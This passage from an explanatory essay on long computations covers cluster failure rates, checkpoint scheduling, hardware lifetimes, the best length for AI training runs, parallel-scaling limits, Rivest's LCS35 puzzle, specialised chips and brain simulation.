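| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Lablup | 504 | 3.2 days | 4.5 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta, largest cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

The best figure in the last column is ten times the worst. Some of the difference comes from how failures were counted, because Lablup's 17 include nodes that had only become slow. But operators can also improve reliability a good deal. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on its new hardware, the longest failure-free run of a job on 1,440 to 2,048 chips rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. Faults also cluster in a few machines, so removing the worst ones helps a lot. Three of Lablup's 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the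 times operators left a node out of a job.

A chip that slows down holds up all the others, and it is harder to notice than one that stops working. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips, in which slow components affected 59% of the jobs running on 512 to 1,024 chips and delayed them by about 35% on average.

Chips can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. In one case that Salpekar and colleagues describe, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers had to work out which server held those parameters and then test it. Investigating such faults took several hours to several days. If a checkpoint also contains the wrong numbers, the engineers have to go back to an older one.

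### How often to save

With a failure every three hours on average, a 12-day computation without checkpoints would have to run for 96 times that interval without one. If failures come at random, the chance of that is *e*^−96, or about 2 in 10^42. With checkpoints, a failure erases only the work done since the last save. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes more time away from the computation.

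The Young–Daly rule, from papers published in 1974 and 2006, gives the best compromise between time spent saving and work lost to failures. Let *C* be the time a save takes, *M* the mean time between failures, and *T* the time between saves.

1. The program spends about *C*/*T* of its time saving.
2. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys *T*/2 of work. There is one failure in every *M*, so the program loses about *T*/(2*M*) of its time this way.
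3. The total waste is *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*). It is smallest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*), equals zero, and solving for *T* gives

*T* = √(2*CM*)

If a save takes 5 minutes and failures come every 3 hours, the program should save every √(2 × 5 × 180) ≈ 42 minutes. Substituting the best *T* into the formula for the waste gives √(2*C*/*M*), or about 24% here.

| Time to save | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Time wasted |
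| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 3.2 days | 3.6 hours | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 3 hours | 42 minutes | 24% |
| 30 seconds | 3 hours | 13 minutes | 7% |
| 30 seconds | 18 minutes | 4 minutes | 24% |

The Llama 3 run wasted less than 10% of its time, even though a failure occurred every three hours. By this formula, each save must have held up the training for less than a minute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions that Meta's engineers worked on shortening both the saves and the restarts.

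The rule leaves out restart time, and it works only if a save takes much less time than the average gap between failures. On a machine that failed every three hours, the 80-minute saves of the simulation that fills JUPITER's memory would be too long for the rule to work. A more exact calculation shows that the simulation would do useful work at most about a third of the time, even if it restarted instantly.

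If restarting is the main cost, *SPARe* recommends a formula by Saxena and colleagues that maximises the share of time the system is available:

*T* = *C* + √(*C*² + 2*C*(*M* + *R*))

where *R* is the restart time. With the same 5 minutes and 3 hours and a restart of 10 minutes, it gives 49 minutes, so in this case the two rules hardly differ.

The wasted share doesn't depend on how long the computation lasts. If 24% of the running time is wasted, a 12-day computation takes about 16 days and a ten-year one takes about 13 years. Failures therefore make long computations slower and more expensive, but they don't limit their length as long as the program completes and saves some new work between failures.

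### When restarting takes too long

Very large clusters come close to violating that condition. Salpekar and colleagues' job on 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 chips, they report a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, before subtracting any work lost since the last checkpoint.

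Restarting also gets slower as a cluster grows. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds for 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds for 98,000. With these effects combined, the 100,000 chips do as much useful work as 44,000 that never fail, while 32,000 chips do as much as about 31,000. Tripling the cluster from 32,000 chips to about 100,000 would therefore increase its useful output by only about 40%.

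Salpekar and colleagues propose a way to avoid stopping everything. They divide the chips into groups of several thousand, and each group trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. After each step, the groups combine their changes to the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops. The others continue while it restarts and copies the latest state of the model from them. It contributes a change of zero during the step in which it catches up, and by the end of that step all the copies match again.

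In a test on 98,000 chips, this method cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3, and Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises useful time to 80%. The model might turn out worse, because the groups that keep running train on less data than planned. The researchers found no significant loss of quality, but they tested this on only 256 chips and extrapolated.

The 18-minute figure is puzzling. If the chips in the larger cluster failed at the same rate as those in the 32,000-chip job, interruptions would come about every 50 minutes, and the old method would achieve 80%. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. So the 44% figure may make the problem look worse than it is, unless the larger cluster is less reliable.

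Keeping a computation running is no longer much of a problem on clusters of around 10,000 chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept a system of 9,600 chips doing useful training 97% of the time over three months.

### How long the hardware lasts

A machine's physical lifetime ends when it breaks and nobody can repair it. Its supported lifetime ends when the manufacturer stops supplying spare parts and software updates. Its economic lifetime ends when the owner would get more computing from the same electricity and floor space by replacing it.

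Operators usually retire supercomputers while most of their parts still work, because the machines are no longer economical to run or have lost support. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran Roadrunner from 2008 to 2013 and switched it off while it was still among the 25 fastest computers in the world, because newer machines did the same work with much less electricity. Japan's K computer ran from 2012 to 2019. Jaguar entered service in 2005 and was permanently retired as the last step in an upgrade to Titan, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Titan User Guide*. Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, and its successor, Summit, from 2018 to 2024. These machines lasted between five and about seven years.

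There is less evidence about how long AI chips last, because most of those in use are only a few years old. Some of the fault types that Lablup lists need only a restart of the program, and others need a reset of the chip or a reboot of the node. The hardware usually works again afterwards, so an interruption every one to ten chip-years doesn't mean that chips last one to ten years. But the published runs lasted weeks or months, so they can't show whether chips wear out faster in their fifth or sixth year of heavy use.

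Companies estimate the economic lifetime of their servers in their accounts. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry complained that such estimates were too long because chipmakers release a better product every two or three years. A longer assumed life makes a company's profits look higher, so the accounts are not neutral evidence. But Burry's complaint is about how soon owners will want to replace their chips, and an outdated chip can still finish a computation.

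A computation can also outlast its machine if somebody copies the checkpoint to a newer machine that can still run the program. The age of the hardware therefore limits how much one machine can contribute, but not how long the whole computation can run.

### What one machine can do in its lifetime

Six years is about 1.9 × 10^8 seconds, so a machine that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s for six years does

10^18 FLOP/s × 1.9 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

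This is an upper limit, because it assumes no failures, maintenance or other users. It is nearly 200 times Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning, but only about 40% of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4.

The comparison with Grok 4 understates the supercomputer's power, though, because FLOP counts for scientific and AI machines are based on different kinds of numbers. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, accurate to about sixteen digits. AI developers often use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which is too few for many simulations but often enough for much of the arithmetic in a neural network. A chip can do far more of these simpler operations each second, and each one still counts as a FLOP.

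RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) gives JUPITER's speed as 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack and more than 40 × 10^18 with 8-bit numbers. The Linpack speed was measured, while the 8-bit speed is a theoretical maximum. Running at that maximum for six years would add up to about 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

If JUPITER achieved 20% of its 8-bit speed, the share Together AI gives for many leading runs, it would do 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It would then finish a computation the size of Grok 4's in about two years instead of 16, if 8-bit numbers were good enough throughout.

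## Whether waiting, more machines or specialised hardware can replace a long run

While computers keep improving, someone who waits and buys a faster machine can finish a long computation before someone who started at once on a slower one. People can also share the work among more machines, or use chips designed for that kind of work. How much this helps depends on how many of the steps must be done in sequence.

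### When to start

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out the best time to start a large computation. The paper is partly a joke, and "slacking" is its word for waiting, but the mathematics is sound. They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, and that the buyer keeps the same machine until the job ends.

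Suppose a job would take *N* months on a machine bought today. After a wait of *s* months, the same money buys a machine 2^(*s*/18) times as fast, so the job ends after

*t* = *s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months

Waiting for one month costs a month, but it also shortens the run by a fraction of about (ln 2)/18, or one part in 26. For a 20-month job, that saves about three weeks, so it's better to start now. For a 100-month job, it saves nearly four months. The cost and the saving balance at 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months. Anyone with a longer job should therefore wait until the newest machine could do it in 26 months, and start then. The wait is

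*s* = 26 × ln(*N*/26) months

For a job of 40 years, or 480 months, this gives a wait of about 76 months, or 6.3 years. Machines are then 18.5 times as fast, so the run takes 2.2 years. A buyer who waits finishes after 8.5 years instead of 40.

| Time on today's machine | Best wait | Running time | Finished after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | none | 2 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |
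| 40 years | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 8.5 years |
| 270 years | 10.4 years | 2.2 years | 12.6 years |
| 320,000 years | 25.8 years | 2.2 years | 27.9 years |

Just above the threshold, there is little to gain. A 41-month job finishes only about three months sooner after a year at the beach.

An exascale machine would need 320,000 years, the figure in the table, to do the computation in Cotra's short-horizon estimate. Waiting cuts the total time to 28 years only if hardware becomes about 150,000 times better in the meantime. Repeating evolution in the same way would require hardware about 10^15 times better, far beyond the millionfold improvement in chips that, according to Forethought, physics might still allow.

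Hardware has also been improving more slowly than Gottbrath and colleagues assumed. If computing power per dollar grows by 35% a year, a figure Epoch AI has used for AI chips, the threshold rises from 26 months to 40. The 40-year job then takes 11.6 years, including 8.3 years of waiting.

Someone who rents machines and can move a checkpoint to a newer one has no reason to wait. If a fixed monthly rent always pays for the latest hardware, and hardware speed doubles every 18 months, the 40-year job will take 6.4 years if it starts today.

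### The longest training run worth doing

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much computation as possible before a deadline *T*. If hardware improves at a rate *g* and the developer buys it at time *S*, the total computation is proportional to

*e*^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

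If the developer buys later, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. Their product is largest when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best run length depends only on how fast hardware improves. A doubling time of 18 months again gives a best run length of 26 months. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about two and a half years, which gives 3.6 years.

Training methods improve too, and a developer who starts later can use the better ones. This has the same effect as faster hardware, so the two rates add up:

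run length = 1 / (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of algorithms)

The growth rates in this formula are natural logarithms of the yearly factors. In a 2025 update, Epoch AI used factors of 1.35 for hardware and 3 for algorithms:

1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 / (0.30 + 1.10) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch's interval for the length of the best run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the algorithms, which may be improving twofold to sixfold a year. Faster chips would change the length only slightly. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, quotes a newer Epoch estimate that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which shortens the best run to 8.0 months.

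In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a podcast interview with Filan, Sevilla said that anyone who planned a ten-year run would be completely outclassed by people who started in its last year. He compared this to sequencing the human genome, where a project with newer technology caught up with one that had started years before. By Epoch's figures, an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day as a ten-year run and costs the same does the equivalent of about 31,000 times as much computation.

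OpenAI had a similar experience with OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained for about ten months, up to April 2019, while engineers kept changing the program and the game kept changing too. They then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new version beat the old one in 98% of games.

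The formula gives a short run because progress is fast. If chips stopped improving, a sharper slowdown than Dettmers forecasts, but algorithms still improved threefold a year, the best run would last 11 months. If algorithms stopped improving too, starting later would bring no advantage, and a ten-year run would do ten times as much computation as a one-year run. So the limit applies to a developer in a race. Anyone can still run a computation for ten years, and in a stagnant field that might be sensible.

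A developer who expects a bigger budget next year has another reason to wait. With the growth rates of 2022, this shortened the best run to 6.5 months. But a developer can also start early and add chips when the money arrives. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for this case, which gives a best run of 10.2 months.

### How long the runs have been

According to Epoch AI, the time spent training the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that continued, it would reach the limit of 8.6 months around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI also publishes estimates for individual models:

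| Model | Published | Days of training | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

Among these models, all the growth in training time came before 2024. Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but five fewer days, because xAI used more and faster chips. If training time grew 1.4-fold a year from 90 days in February 2025, it would not reach 8.6 months until the spring of 2028. A few developers with smaller clusters have trained models for longer, including Falcon-180B for 180 days in 2023 and LG's EXAONE 4.0 for 133 days in 2025.

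The run lengths published in 2026 are short, but they aren't for the largest models. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputing, worked out from a Microsoft technical report that the main training run for MAI-Base-1 took about three weeks (510 hours) on 8,192 chips. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days on up to 512 older chips for a model that took about a hundredth as much computation as MAI-Base-1. The companies with the largest models mostly keep these details secret, so outsiders can't tell whether their runs are getting longer again.

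Developers don't seem to plan their runs by the formula, either. In 2023, researchers compared it with 95 past runs and found that the average run used a type of chip released two and a half years earlier, which roughly doubled the cost of the computation. New chips appear only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. The formula also counts the full price of the chips against one run, although their owner can reuse them afterwards. The longest run in the sample lasted six months, which was consistent with most versions of the limit but also with many other theories.

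The formula is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit than as a description of how developers decide. They probably care more about whether another month of training would improve the model enough to justify a later release.

### Sharing the work

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what extra processors can do. If a fraction *f* of a job is serial and *n* processors share the rest equally, the job runs faster by a factor of

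1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*)

Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and five of those hours are work that can't be split among machines. With ten machines, the job takes 5 + 95/10 = 14.5 hours. With a hundred, it takes just under six hours, and with a thousand, 5.1, but no number of machines can bring it below five.

Some kinds of learning can be split efficiently among many copies of a program running at once. DeepMind fitted AlphaStar's 400,000 years of play into 44 days this way. A program that has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a laboratory experiment or a customer's reply, can't save time like this unless its developers can simulate it.

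At each step in training a language model, the program makes predictions for a batch of text and then updates the model's parameters. Each step needs the parameters from the one before, so the steps must run in order, but many chips can share the work on a batch. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, so the run needed only about 100,000 steps.

A developer with more chips can use bigger batches and take fewer steps, but only up to a point. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off between computation and steps in terms of a "critical" batch size, which varies by task. The table shows the computation and steps a run needs to reach a given result, compared with the minimum of each.

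| Batch size, compared with the critical size | Total computation | Number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one tenth | 1.1 times the minimum | 11 times the minimum |
| equal | 2 times | 2 times |
| ten times | 11 times | 1.1 times |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that size nearly halves the number of steps but takes 5.5 times as much computation. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that the critical batch size increases with the amount of training data. Longer training runs, which developers most want to speed up, can therefore make use of more chips.

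### When communication takes over

The chips also have to combine their results at every step. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this problem in training Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a Swiss supercomputer. The chips exchanged many small messages, each with a fixed delay (latency), and these delays added up even when the network had capacity to spare. The engineers merged the small messages into fewer large ones. After this and other changes, 4,096 chips did the work about 100 times as fast as 32 chips, which is about 80% of the ideal 128-fold gain.

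By Amdahl's law, a serial share of only 0.2% would explain the lost 20%. If that share accounted for the whole loss, no number of chips could train the model more than about 500 times faster than the original 32. Communication can take more time as a cluster grows, though engineers can find ways to reduce it. *Tula* (2026) describes cases in which a smaller group of processors processes the training data faster than a larger group using the same batch size, because it spends less time communicating.

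Many new models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the network. This saves arithmetic but requires more communication, because the parts a token needs may be on different chips. Nvidia warns that these exchanges, which happen in every layer at every step, can eventually take so long that adding chips no longer speeds up training. Nvidia sells racks of 72 closely connected chips as a remedy, so it has an interest in the problem, but the engineers working on Apertus met a similar problem.

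A larger run in the same three months requires more chips, and each chip then has less to do per step. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated the effects of this in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) gives two limits from this line of research. Past about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a three-month run would be inefficient because its chips would spend too much time waiting for data. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a step would have to finish in less time than a message takes to travel between chips.

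The first limit is 40 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach it around the middle of 2028 and the second limit in late 2033. Cotra's short-horizon estimate of 10^31 FLOP is just under the second limit, but her genome estimate of 3 × 10^33 exceeds it. Her figures assume roughly the methods of 2020, and better algorithms have already reduced them. But if AGI did need as much computation as the genome estimate, extra machines could not make up for a short run, and developers would need a longer run or a way to learn from much larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, might allow much bigger runs.

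Chips could also communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes, which makes it practical to connect distant data centres. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) models the slowest link between centres as having a hundred times the delay and a fortieth of the capacity of a link within one. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster each.

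The supply of chips is a more immediate constraint. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training computation to longer runs, so if runs stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow faster to maintain that growth. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-4 used about 25,000 chips, and quotes an estimate from Epoch's Josh You that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 newer ones. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while that of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year. The largest sites can grow faster than the total supply for a while by taking a bigger share of it, but not indefinitely.

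In June 2026, Nvidia announced a benchmark time of seven minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips. The benchmark covers only a small piece of training, enough to compare one machine with another, so the result doesn't mean that long runs have disappeared. Meta's actual training of that model took 89 days on up to twice as many chips, though they were older.

### A computation designed to be serial

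In 1999, the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that he meant to take 35 years to solve. Known as LCS35, it marked the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The solver starts with 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number *n*. With *n* = 55, for example, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 36, 31, 26. The fourth number is 36 because 16² = 256, which leaves a remainder of 36 when divided by 55.

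Nobody knows how to start the thousandth squaring before finishing the 999th, so a second computer doesn't help. In his slides *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, Rivest (2019) compared this to asking whether two women could have a baby in four and a half months.

Rivest (1999) assumed a speed of 3,000 squarings a second in the program he used to create the puzzle. At that rate, the puzzle would have taken about 850 years to solve, but he expected computers to keep getting faster, and they did so more quickly than he had allowed for. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 on the kind of Intel processor found in home computers (MIT CSAIL, *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*). A second team, Cryptophage, solved it less than a month later on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for one task.

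| | Squarings a second | Time for the whole puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivest's assumption for 1999 | 3,000 | 850 years |
| Fabrot's home-computer processor | about 780,000 | 3 years and 3 months |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | about 15 million | 2 months |

The FPGA was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's processor. Squaring a number hundreds of digits long involves many small multiplications, and a suitable circuit can do these at the same time, even though the squarings must come one after another. Cryptophage also used a new squaring method designed by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University. A chip made only for this task could probably have been faster still.

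Rivest said that the challenge of 80 trillion squarings remained unbroken, but that each squaring had become much faster than he had predicted. Fabrot's head start of about three years shrank to 25 days by the finish, much as Gottbrath and colleagues would have expected. Rivest has since set a replacement puzzle that should last until 2034, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

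Rivest didn't need to do the squarings. He had made *n* by multiplying two secret prime numbers, and anyone who knows them can calculate the answer almost at once. A sequence of steps that looks unavoidable may therefore be unavoidable only for people who don't know the shortcut. Nobody has shown that learning to be intelligent requires a long sequence. GPT-3's training took 100,000 steps, each with an enormous amount of parallel arithmetic, compared with the puzzle's 80 trillion tiny ones.

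### Chips for neural networks

Manufacturers originally designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images for video games. An ordinary processor has a few complicated cores that are good at following one chain of instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units. These units suit neural networks because training is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers.

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialised. The first, which Google described in 2017, had 65,536 small multipliers arranged in a square, as many as the original Connection Machine had processors. Numbers passed from one multiplier to the next without returning to memory in between. Google reported that the chip ran the company's trained networks 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and GPUs of the time. The first TPU could only run trained networks, but later versions can also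 train them.

These chips are fast only if they do many operations on each number they fetch. *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives figures for Nvidia's H100, which can do 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s but read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program has to do about 295 operations for every byte it reads. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables takes about 2 billion operations on 6 million bytes, or 333 per byte, which is just enough. Producing text for one user takes only about one operation per byte, because the chip reads every parameter for each new token and uses it once, so it runs at about 0.3% of its full speed. Companies use more of that speed by serving many users at once, but this doesn't make a single chain of thought any faster.

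Better software often speeds up the same chips. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports gains of about 20% for AMD's chips and 20% to 85% for Nvidia's in the November 2026 round of benchmarks. Nvidia's largest entry used 10,240 GPUs and Google's used 8,192 TPUs, but the companies didn't run all the same tests, so the results don't show which kind of chip is better for the largest jobs.

For small models, waiting for better chips and methods has saved time as well as money. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy's equivalent of GPT-2 trains in three hours on eight H100s, whereas OpenAI needed a week on 32 TPUs to train the original.

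Specialised chips also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best one. Researchers had worked out most of the main ideas behind modern neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks succeeded only when people began training them on GPUs. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with a handful of GPUs.

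Hooker worried that the same thing could be happening again. A method that doesn't consist mainly of multiplying large tables will run slowly on today's chips, so researchers may drop it before they find out how good it is. This is another possible reason why nobody has found Byrnes's simpler algorithm. It also makes his claim about a gaming PC less plausible, since a brain-like program with sparse connections might need a kind of chip that nobody makes in large numbers.

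### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, is the most direct attempt to build such a chip. It usually stores each connection's strength next to the circuit that uses it, which avoids many fetches from distant memory. Its neurons also signal only occasionally, as biological ones do, and use little energy the rest of the time.

The largest system Intel has announced, Hala Point (2024), has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 chips, and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel compared its neuron count to that of an owl's brain and said the system could run its neurons up to 20 times as fast as biological ones. But its neurons are much simpler than an owl's, and nobody has found a program that makes them do what an owl does.

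Some neuromorphic machines give up size for speed. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, uses electrical circuits that behave like neurons but run about 1,000 times faster, so a year of a network's activity would take less than nine hours. This could replace a long run if the network were large enough, but each chip has only 512 neurons.

Results with language models are modest so far. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters for Intel's Loihi 2, the chip used in Hala Point. They reported up to three times the speed and half the energy use of a conventional model on a small GPU. These were early results for inference, with a model several hundred times smaller than GPT-3. They suggest that neuromorphic chips could run some models faster and with less energy, but are little evidence that such chips could shorten the training of a large one.

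### Simulating a brain

Supercomputers have also simulated networks of neurons, which shows how long it takes to copy biology instead of looking for a more efficient program. In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the connections in a human brain. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. They had connected the neurons at random to test the software, so the network couldn't do anything useful.

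| Machine | Network | Detail of each neuron | Computing time for one second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion neurons, connected at random | a single point with a voltage | 40 minutes |
| K computer, published 2020 | 68 billion neurons, a human-sized cerebellum | a single point | nearly 10 minutes |
| Fugaku, 2025 | about 9 million neurons, a mouse's whole cortex | a branching tree with hundreds of parts | about 32 seconds |

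The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has most of a person's neurons, but they are small and arranged fairly regularly, which made them easier to simulate than the same number of neurons from the cortex. The model reproduced activity that occurs in animals during a simple eye movement. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku, K's successor, is much smaller but more realistic. It has 26 billion synapses and includes the shapes of individual neurons.

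Researchers at Jülich, where JUPITER stands, have announced plans for a network of about 20 billion neurons, roughly as many as in the human cortex. They based the plan on tests with smaller networks, which show that one this large should fit in JUPITER's memory. Fitting in memory doesn't settle how fast the network would run, or whether anyone knows enough about the connections in a human brain to make it behave like one.

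At the speed of the 2013 simulation, 32 years of learning would take 77,000 years. Even at the speed of the mouse cortex simulation, it would take about 1,000 years. But copying neurons is wasteful, as Byrnes argued. In the 40 minutes it needed to simulate one second, K could do about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP at its Linpack speed, or 25,000 times as much as Carlsmith thought was probably enough for one second of a whole brain. Much of that capacity goes unused in a simulation because the processors spend much of their time moving data and exchanging signals.

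A bigger machine can simulate a bigger brain but may not run it any faster. Brain simulations often advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so running in real time means completing 10,000 steps a second, and each step depends on the one before. Small enough networks can already run at this speed. In 2022, Anno Kurth and colleagues at Jülich simulated about 77,000 neurons, the number under a square millimetre of cortex, faster than real time on a single node. They wanted the extra speed to study learning and development, which take hours or days in a living brain.
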